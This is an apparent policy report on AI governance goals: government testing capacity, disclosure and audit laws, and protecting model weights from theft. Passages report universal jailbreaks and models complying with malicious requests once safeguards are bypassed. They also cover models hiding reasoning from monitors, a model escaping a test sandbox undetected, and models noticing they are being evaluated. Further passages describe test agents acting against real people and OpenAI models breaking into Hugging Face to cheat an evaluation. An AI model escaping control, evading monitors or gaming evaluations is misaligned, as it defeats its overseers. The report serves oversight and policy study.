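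Agreement between opponents deserves more weight than agreement between allies, even when the opponents have read each other's work. Kapoor and Narayanan had reason to attack proposals based on fear of superintelligence, and the workshop that led to *Common Ground* began as a search for disagreement. Still, the participants were willing to spend two days together, and critics who reject the other camp outright were less likely to attend.

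A goal that recurs across plans is also one a funder can support before choosing between them, even if the authors copied it from one another. A funder torn between *AI 2040* and the MIRI agreement can support verification, which is a goal of both. However, the six plans might cover too narrow a range for this purpose. None comes from a Chinese institution, for example, although two depend on China's consent.

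At a more general level, RAND researchers Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI. One is an "ecosystem" in which people live alongside AI and keep meaningful control over their own future. The other is a global security architecture that keeps rival powers stable enough for anyone to build that ecosystem.

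Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese version of the paper for a research centre at Fudan University, singled out the claim that the United States and China both want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". Almost any government could agree with that, and it settles very little, since an American official could cite it in favour of export controls and a Chinese official against them. Agreement on a narrower question, such as which AI incidents the two governments would report to each other and how quickly, would be better evidence of common ground.

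## Technical expertise inside government

Of the six goals, government expertise had the broadest support in the published plans, but a minister or funder who wants more of it needs a narrower target. Government technical capacity means a state's own ability to examine frontier AI. It has four parts: staff who can test models, testing equipment, access to models before release, and authority to act on the findings.

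A government can spend heavily on AI without building technical expertise of its own. Consultants hired by a ministry take their know-how with them when the contract ends. A tax office can run a chatbot for years without anyone in government learning whether the model behind it could help someone attack a power grid. A parliament can also regulate AI when no official can check whether companies comply. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found this gap in policy documents from the EU, the United States and China. For example, both the EU and the United States had told developers to report very large training runs, but nobody had a way to verify whether a large model was in training. They warned that badly designed rules could burden research and favour the largest companies.

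Skilled testers, early access to models, and authority over developers each lose much of their value if one of the others is missing. Without early access, skilled testers can examine only models that are already on sale, and if they have access but no authority, they can only ask the developer to fix the dangers they find.

### The argument for building it early

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

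1. Every plan for a safe transition needs a state that can tell what AI models can do.
2. Companies' own reports are not enough to tell it.
3. Expertise takes years to build, and a government can't buy it in a crisis.
4. Governments should therefore build it now.

Not every plan needs technical expertise inside government. Karnofsky's playbook would benefit from it but doesn't depend on it, and state testers would have little to do in Greenblatt's Plan D, which relies on a small team inside one company. The plans also need different kinds of knowledge. Inspectors under the MIRI agreement would have to recognise a banned training run, while Narayanan and Kapoor want officials who can follow how AI spreads through the economy. A laboratory that measures how well models can hack would help little with either task.

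The claim about companies' reports is easier to defend. Each company tests mainly its own models, by its own methods, and has a commercial interest in the result. A state can run the same test on rival companies' models and can use secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. But this only shows that someone outside the company should check, and private auditors could do some of this. Government tests may also be poor. In 2024 Reuel and colleagues noted that many risks had no evaluation, and that nobody knew how far to trust the existing ones.

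Governments need to build technical expertise before a crisis, because even two years, which is fast for a public body, is far too long once a crisis has begun. In 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began choosing encryption standards to withstand quantum computers. It issued the first three in August 2024, according to *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a page from its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. Britain was quicker with AI. It founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes research on more than 30 frontier systems over the following two years.

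A government might use outside experts instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) names several research centres that already work for the US Defense Department and have secure facilities and technical staff. These centres can help at short notice because the government has funded them for years, so the example mostly supports early investment, though it also shows that the experts needn't all be civil servants.

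The conclusion also depends on cost and the risk of harm. The cost is low. The US centre for testing AI receives $10 million a year, about 1% of what staff at one charitable funder expected to direct to AI grants in 2026. The risk of harm is a more serious worry and depends on which part of the state holds the expertise.

### Four governments' arrangements

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of Britain's science and technology department, has more than 100 technical staff and calls itself the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI tests leading systems before and after release, passes its findings to the developers and works with the country's cybersecurity and defence scientists. Developers cooperate voluntarily, and AISI has no legal power to demand a model or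 stop a release.

AISI's American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISSI's budget is about one-eighth of AISI's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. In April the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since.

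CAISI has also stopped publishing its test reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The reports had given the public useful information. In September 2025, for example, the centre reported that the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

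Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House, partly because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that politics will bias the centre's findings, while supporters expect it to gain influence and perhaps money.

Much of the American work now happens elsewhere, under an executive order of June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. Developers who take part give the government access to any model above a classified threshold, called a "covered frontier model", for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected "trusted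 partners". Taking part is voluntary, and a clause quoted in the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* rules out any mandatory licence or clearance. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September.

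The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation suggests that the research centres assess models against the standard and leave the final decision to the agencies. American capacity is probably much larger than CAISI's budget implies, but outsiders have little way to judge it.

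The EU has the strongest legal powers among the Western bodies. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as engineers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

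China's counterpart to AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing universities and laboratories that started in February 2025. Power over companies lies with a separate body, the Cyberspace Administration, which requires many public-facing AI services to pass a security assessment before launch. Those assessments give a lot of weight to political content, so passing one is little evidence of whether a model could escape human control.

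| Body | Resources | Access to models | Authority over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Over 100 technical staff, about $80 million a year | Voluntary, before and after release | None |
| US CAISSI | $10 million a year | Voluntary | None |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff, many of them not engineers | The Commission can demand it | Orders, withdrawal and fines |
| Chinese network and Cyberspace Administration | Existing laboratories, plus a national regulator | Assessment of many public services before launch | The regulator can block a launch |

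None of the four clearly meets the full definition. Britain has testers and early access but can't compel anyone, while the EU can compel companies but has fewer testing specialists.

### What the British tests found

AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. In early results, the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

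Companies often use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning so that they can stop the monitored model before it does harm. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to map how this oversight might weaken. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties this oversight relies on were weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated.

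*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports an experiment that measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. As models work out more without writing, monitors have less reasoning to read. Researchers also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.

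In another experiment, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach. The monitor had access only to their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

That 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. Researchers had also switched off the model's safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself. In one test described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Good behaviour under those conditions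 is weak evidence of good behaviour in use, which is a further difficulty for any tester, public or private.

These findings support the case for government testers fairly well. AISI compared models from competing companies on the same tasks, and it had a version of Mythos 5.2 that customers never saw. The findings also show how quickly a team's knowledge would become outdated if the team stopped work for a year.

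Testing can itself do harm. In August AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing could resume by October. Governments should therefore budget for secure equipment from the start, though one that assembles a testing team in a hurry may well skimp on it.

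### A judgment on cryptography within three days

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results that one of its AI models had found on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several of NIST's new encryption standards. The main result was a faster way for a quantum computer to solve some lattice problems. If it had broken the standards, governments and companies would have been switching to encryption that was already unsafe.

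On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the research and "remains confident" in the standards, and it told organisations to move to them faster. NIST could answer so quickly because it had spent eight years choosing the standards and already had people who understood them, whereas a government that began recruiting cryptographers on 30 November would not have hired any by then.

The case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because outsiders reached the same conclusion first. Anthropic had shared the results with several independent cryptographers on 16 November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published on the same day as the results, explains that the new attack would need vastly more computation against NIST's standards than the best attacks already known. CIRG expected the method to improve and recommended that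 NIST add standards based on other kinds of mathematics. NIST gave no technical reasons of its own, and it was judging standards it had chosen. A minister with no cryptographers could have read the outside assessment and reached the same view, but would have needed some expertise to know whether to trust it.

A second set of discoveries went worse for the public. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said that AI companies had privately told the government of discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. They said there was no immediate, widespread threat, but not which encryption was affected. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's statement names no algorithms either and doesn't seem to address the private discoveries. Specialists tried to infer the affected encryption from the government's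 advice, and some suspected a widely used form of elliptic-curve encryption. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade that costs more than a planned one and takes down important systems.

The state had expertise in both cases, but in the second, the people who had to replace their encryption got little benefit from it. NIST may have had good reasons for staying silent, since naming a weakness also helps attackers. But a government that wants people to act on its judgment has to be able to explain it, or at least let trusted outsiders check it.

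### Knowledge, incentives and room to act

Muehlhauser reported that some critics expect expertise in government to be harmless but not decisive. AISI's record is consistent with that view. Its first trends report deliberately made no policy recommendations, and although AISI worked with companies on their safeguards, the companies might have strengthened them anyway. The best reply is that other goals depend on this expertise, since chip inspections, audits and treaties all need officials who understand the technology. At $10 million or even $80 million a year, the expertise can be worth its cost without being decisive.

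The commenter weeatquince told Muehlhauser that making government "smart" was not enough, because officials also need good incentives and room to act. The comment drew on COM-B, a behavioural science framework which holds that people change their behaviour only when they have the capability, opportunity and motivation to do so. The framework fits the American case well. CAISI's staff may be capable of testing an AI model but lack the opportunity if its developer declines to provide it. Their motivation to report bad news may also suffer if they answer informally to a White House that wants the country to lead in AI. More training would fix neither problem. A funder who accepts this point would spend some of the money on establishing legal powers, secure appointments and a duty to publish.

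Staff who move between companies and government can also have conflicts of interest. Testers need recent experience of frontier models, and most people who have it got it at a frontier developer. Some will own shares in the companies they examine or hope to work there later. Governments can make recruits sell their shares and wait before returning to industry, but each condition shrinks an already small pool of candidates. The research centres proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would avoid part of the conflict, because their contracts would restrict outside work and they wouldn't depend on developers for funding.

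More worryingly, a state that understands AI better might use it to race harder, to spy or to control its own citizens. Events in 2026 suggest that Marsh gave too little weight to the added risk of concentrated power by treating it as a minor drawback. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the executive order has agencies assess AI for offensive as well as defensive cyber operations. In December, as Soghoian recounts, Reuters reported that the NSA had halted AI companies' research on cryptography and proposed getting a "first look" at any future findings. Because the NSA gathers intelligence by reading other people's messages, it has an obvious use for weaknesses in encryption and may want to keep them secret.

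Government expertise can still be a good goal, but whether it does more good than harm depends on which institution has it. A civilian institute that publishes most of its findings and reports to the legislature is less useful to a secret programme than an intelligence agency. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because detailed results on weapons or hacking would help criminals. The arrangement most likely to be beneficial across a range of circumstances would therefore have a security agency run the classified tests and a civilian body that can inspect them and tell the public what it concluded.

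Developers can withdraw voluntary access. A company might do so when it falls behind a rival or expects a test to go badly, which is when the state would most want access. A law like the EU's removes that option. But a company under legal orders may hand over only what the law requires, whereas voluntary cooperation gave AISI an unreleased model without its safeguards for its sandbox experiment. Companies also benefit from cooperating. OpenAI, for example, asked American policymakers to give the Commerce Department's centre more money and support. A sensible law would leave the voluntary arrangements in place and let the state demand access if they fail.

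### Pay and hiring

Pay limits governments' ability to hire and keep technical experts. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000 a year, and AISI has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000. Frontier developers often pay experienced researchers several times as much. Governments can offer a public purpose, secret information and early access to many companies' models, which attract some people for a few years. Many of them will probably leave, so a testing team has to plan for turnover.

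Slow recruitment may matter as much as pay. Defense One (2026) reported that the US Tech Force, a federal scheme to recruit technologists, began in December 2025 and had hired only ten people by late May. Losing specialists is quicker than recruiting them. A NIST official told CyberScoop that the agency had made progress on testing encryption products "in spite of the loss" of staff, and that the queue would be much shorter if they had stayed.

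Governments need fewer technical staff if they share tools. In June 2026 AISI released parts of the software it uses for evaluations, so smaller countries don't have to build their own from scratch. Stable funding would help governments recruit the staff they still need. In the same month a committee of the US House of Representatives advanced a bill that would establish the American centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill passed, a researcher choosing between the centre and a better-paid job would have more reason to expect the centre to still exist in three years.

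## Disclosure and outside auditing of AI developers

Government testers can examine only the models they know about, and a company can use its best model internally for months before anyone outside hears of it. Disclosure rules make companies reveal certain facts without waiting for a request, and audits let outsiders check what the companies reveal. The goal has five parts, each of which tells different people different things:

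- **Published safety frameworks** are a company's written rules for finding and managing severe risks. They tell the public what the company has promised.
- **Incident reports** tell a regulator what has gone wrong, such as a model escaping its developer's control.
- **Independent audits** tell a regulator or the public whether the company keeps its promises. An audit in this sense examines the company, while an outside evaluation tests a model.
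- **Whistleblower protection** lets employees tell the authorities what a company has hidden without losing their jobs for it.
- **Information on automated research** shows how much of a company's own AI research AI already does, and how much faster the work goes as a result.

### Does transparency help under every worldview?

In their essay for Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team called transparency "broadly beneficial in a variety of worldviews". They wanted companies to tell the public quickly about capability trends, the rules they try to instil in their models, their methods of control, and any related incidents and test results. They also wanted auditors to examine systems during training as well as at the end, and the law to protect independent researchers who probe models for flaws.

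Disclosure is appealing partly because it can show people who disagree which of them is wrong. If AI takes over most of a company's research, barely faster progress would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, while a tripling of its pace would support the other side's. The evidence would also help legislators who have no view on the matter. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, describes how acting early may lock in bad rules while waiting may leave the public exposed. A law that first produces evidence therefore has value in itself. Some people who are wary of regulation also support disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

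Both sides of the joint essay agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous. If AI did most of a company's research and the company kept its best model for that work, anyone who judged progress by the products on sale would think the frontier was well behind where it really was. Marsh thinks a significant share of AGI development already happens in secret, and warns that a government without oversight of this development may soon be unable to tell where the frontier is. Marsh also attributes much of the risk of concentrated power to company leaders acting in secret.

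"A variety of worldviews" is a weaker claim than "every worldview", though. The essay also mostly considers people who would use the information for oversight, but rivals would read it too.

### The law in late 2026

*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report "critical safety incidents". The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

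New York's RAISE Act copies much of this. It also creates an oversight office with power to write rules and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the law firm DWT's guide, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) identifies Illinois as the only American state that requires an independent audit of developers' safety practices.

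The EU's AI Act sets broad duties, and companies can sign a voluntary code of practice that spells out how to meet them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the EU covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state. The EU's main threshold is 10²⁵ operations used in training, a tenth of California's, and its AI Office can also designate models below that threshold.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
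|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Signed July 2026 | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | Optional, but companies must disclose how far they used them | As in California | Mandatory audit | The code calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions |
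| Whistleblower protection | Special protection for risk staff | None in the act | Yes | A general EU directive |

Audit requirements have been the hardest part to get into law. An earlier version of SB 53 required yearly audits from 2030, a date a California Assembly committee chose to give the young audit industry time to grow. Legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill, and New York's legislators removed a similar one after fierce opposition. Under the EU code, a company can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it can't find qualified evaluators.

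Late amendments also narrowed California's whistleblower protection, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the late changes also excluded contractors and lowered the maximum fine, which had been $10 million. "Illusion" is a little strong, because other employees can still use the state's general whistleblower law, and the special protection does help those who qualify. For example, once an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But the engineers who train a model may be the first to notice a sudden jump in capability, and many of them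 fall outside the special protection.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft bill that would require developers to report risks and incidents to the federal AI testing centre, which would license independent auditors. The bill would also override state laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the law firm DWT considers California's and New York's laws likely targets.

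### What the state laws miss

Many of the American disclosure rules apply when a company releases a model, so they reveal little about models used only inside the company for research. California and New York partly address this by requiring large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. California's SB 53 was originally meant to make these assessments public, but the final law keeps them confidential.

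The summaries cover risk, and a company could file every one on time without stating how much of its research is done by AI. This helps explain why strategists increasingly asked for that information in 2026. Ziosi and colleagues list fully automated AI research among the challenges California still has to address. Useful figures might include the share of experiments that AI agents design and run without human help, and how long a given improvement takes compared with a year earlier. Neither figure would reveal how the company made the improvement.

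The incident rules have a different gap, which became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI disclosed what happened, but California said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

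SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if this shows a materially higher risk of such a catastrophe. The theft of model weights is reportable in its own right only if someone dies or is hurt. The EU code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit what happened in July much better.

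A threshold based on harm also delays the warning. Regulators could learn from failures that hurt nobody before similar ones cause harm, but California's rules mostly leave those failures out. The public will have to wait for basic figures, since the state's first anonymised summary of incidents isn't due until 2027.

### Safety records under existing powers

Officials can demand information without a disclosure law. In August 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and on 29 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

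Two weeks later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, went further and sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) cited a person familiar with the inquiry, who said each demand ran to more than 50 pages and also covered marketing materials. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs models.

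The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it might have a case against a company that advertised its models as safe when the company's own records showed otherwise. Published safety frameworks give the agency more statements to compare with those records. The FTC already has this power, and it doesn't depend on the state laws.

But an investigation starts after something has gone wrong, and the public may never see the documents. Consumer law is also poorly suited to addressing secret progress, because a model used only for research inside a company has no consumers to deceive. The FTC inquiry is good evidence that governments can investigate incidents without waiting for new laws, but much weaker evidence that they can do without regular reporting.

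### Have frameworks changed what companies do?

The clearest example is OpenAI's handling of its Astra model. In August 2026 the company told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. The framework required stronger safeguards, so OpenAI slowed development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later confirmed the rating and described several weeks in which the company delayed parts of the model's development and release.

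This is OpenAI's own account, and the company might have paused without any framework, since its models had attacked Hugging Face only weeks earlier. But it had publicly committed to a threshold, which would have made carrying on as before harder to defend. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

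In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. In it, the company promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) found no such tiers in the documents for the next three major releases, including Astra. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges at least three violations. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied and that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, but the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control.

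OpenAI seems to have changed its conduct because of a framework it adopted voluntarily, but its critics say it ignored the one it wrote to comply with SB 53. The maximum fine for three violations would be $3 million, or 0.6% of the revenue at which the law's main duties begin, so a fine would matter mainly for the publicity.

Evidence from other companies is also discouraging. CSIS cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. A separate tracker graded companies on safety commitments that many of them had signed in Seoul in 2024, and gave Anthropic a B− and the other leading developers a C or worse. Neither source shows what the companies would have done without the commitments, but publishing a promise doesn't ensure that a company keeps it.

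### Paperwork, auditors and small firms

SB 53 makes it easy for disclosure to become a formality. A company must address ten topics in its framework, but it largely decides what to promise on each. Because it can be fined for breaking those promises, it has a reason to promise little and avoid detail. Regulators could counter this by setting minimum requirements for what the frameworks contain. New York's office has broad power to write such rules, but California's agency does not.

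Audits should help, but an auditor whom a company chooses and pays has a reason to please it. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led work on risk mitigation for the EU code, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework", and hiring an auditor only partly solves that problem. The draft federal bill would have the government license auditors, which might keep out the worst. Having regulators choose the auditor and charge the industry would be a stronger remedy. New York already makes large developers share the cost of its oversight office, so legislators could extend that levy to audits. It would still be unclear whether enough qualified auditors exist.

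The objection about small firms is weaker against the current laws. A start-up that builds products on someone else's model has no duties under SB 53 or RAISE. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must report incidents, but its report on a new model only has to include basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Stricter rules could strengthen the objection. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to require companies to monitor models during training and strengthen their security. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said that smaller competitors might not be able to absorb such costs as easily. But high thresholds are also risky. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, he warned that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

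### Rivals and races

Disclosure can also help competitors. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish, as long as they keep the full text for five years and, where they safely can, describe what they removed and why. This deals with most of the problem, but it lets the company make the first judgement about what counts as a secret.

Redaction does less to prevent races, because the news that something is possible can be enough to start one. OpenAI's announcement that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance gave defenders information they needed, but it also showed every rival that such a model was possible. An announcement that AI was doing most of a company's research might have a much larger effect. Supporters of disclosure can reply that rivals hear rumours anyway. They can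 also argue that a government may take greater risks if it imagines a large gap in capabilities than if it knows the gap is small, but that argument fails if the gap really is large.

Disclosure can prompt rivals to speed up, so transparency as a whole isn't good in every future. Incident reports, audits and whistleblower protection come closest to that, because they mostly reveal failures, which give rivals little reason to speed up. Publishing figures on automated research is riskier. A regulator could reduce the risk by receiving the figures in confidence and publishing them later or in aggregate. But the public would then depend on that regulator to warn them, and a government that wanted to win the race might withhold the warning.

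## Protecting model weights from theft

Disclosure laws let companies withhold security details, because publishing them could help someone steal a model. A thief would mainly want the weights, which are the product of everything the developer spent on chips, data and research. RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Yet the weights of such a model take up only terabytes and fit on a few ordinary hard drives. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent for about 750 words of output.

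The theft of model weights is permanent because the developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's computers or find out how many more copies exist. By RAND's count, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly by early 2024. One was from Meta and the other from the French company Mistral.

Model weights are easier to protect than a developer's other secrets, such as a model's basic design, which many employees need to know and can remember. Nobody can memorise terabytes of weights, and few people need to read them all, so a company can let its staff use a model through software that doesn't let them copy the weights.

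Because model weights are large, limiting how fast data can leave their storage also slows theft. If a model takes up two terabytes and the only link out of its storage carries one megabyte a second, copying the model would take about 23 days of continuous transfer, which gives the company time to notice. The same link could still carry about 200 answers of 750 words every second. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

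### RAND's five security levels

RAND researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary good practice, such as regular software updates |
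| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on monitored servers, and outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists and the company's own staff | Fewer people with access, and two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, and four layers |
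| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone, and eight layers |

A security level describes an outcome, so a company can't reach it just by completing a checklist. A company can also drop a level without changing anything if attackers improve, so a claim to have reached a level needs a date. For example, if criminals get tools as good as OpenAI's Astra at finding unknown flaws, defences that met SL3 in 2024 may no longer meet it.

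RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that nobody could protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical group includes engineers from frontier developers, has since drafted requirements for SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Few states would spend that much to save the cost of training a model. The draft is mainly meant for a company close to fully automating AI research, whose models could be worth far more to a state than they cost to train.

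The draft would change how such a company works:

- **People:** anyone who enters the most sensitive areas unescorted needs the highest of five vetting grades and works under a two-person rule. Private vetting may not be enough, so companies may need the government's help.
- **Buildings:** sites follow American standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with controlled entry chambers and shielding against stray signals.
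- **Networks:** research and training run on a network with no outside connection. Each store of weights stays in one building, and large transfers between sites travel on encrypted drives, which may make it impossible to train one model across several sites.
- **Hardware:** AI chips decrypt the model only inside themselves, and keep it from the computer that hosts them. Current chips don't fully do this, and new security features take years to develop.

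RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a company had to reduce the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. SL5 is therefore best understood as a way to make theft slower, more expensive and less likely, rather than to rule it out.

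### Do other plans depend on secure weights?

Among the six published plans, only *Superintelligence Strategy* clearly requires secure weights. It can also be argued that nearly every plan implicitly depends on them, because a lead in AI development, a pause, a limit set by treaty and a company's safety rules would all fail if someone else could steal the model. This argument is stronger for some of these measures than for others.

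Weight theft most obviously threatens a company's lead. In Greenblatt's Plan C, the leading company spends two to nine months of its lead on safety work, and a rival who steals its newest model can wipe out most of that time. But the rival still needs enough compute to run many copies, along with the software and know-how that make the model useful. The stolen model also becomes outdated as the leader keeps improving. If each theft takes six months, the thief stays about six months behind, so imperfect security can preserve much of a lead. Securing weights does little to protect a lead that rests on research ideas, which can leak separately.

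A company or country that pauses alone when it already has a dangerous model depends heavily on security, because a thief could take the model and continue training it. Security matters less when all the capable developers pause together and inspectors watch their data centres, because a thief would then have little chance to improve a stolen model. Even without theft, a lone pause fails if rivals are close to building an equivalent model themselves.

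A state could evade a treaty that caps training runs by stealing a finished model, since inspectors would have no training run to detect. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) therefore combines a treaty with a requirement that companies tell their government how they protect weights. The treaty depends less on weight security if the cap takes effect before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because there is then nothing dangerous to steal. Treaty members also may not need to guard against one another. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends defending against the strongest attackers, except those inside a credible safety regime.

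The inference is most reliable for a company's safety rules against misuse. Filters, monitoring and bans on abusive customers run on the company's systems, so they don't apply to a stolen copy, which the thief can also retrain to stop refusing requests. The inference fails if the thief could have downloaded an equally capable model for free. Securing the weights also can't make up for safety rules that fail inside the company, where staff and the models themselves already have access.

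### What companies have achieved

Companies rarely say which of RAND's levels they meet. In the talk *Security*, a leader of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. If this informed guess is right, most of the industry was at least one full level below what would stop routine state operations.

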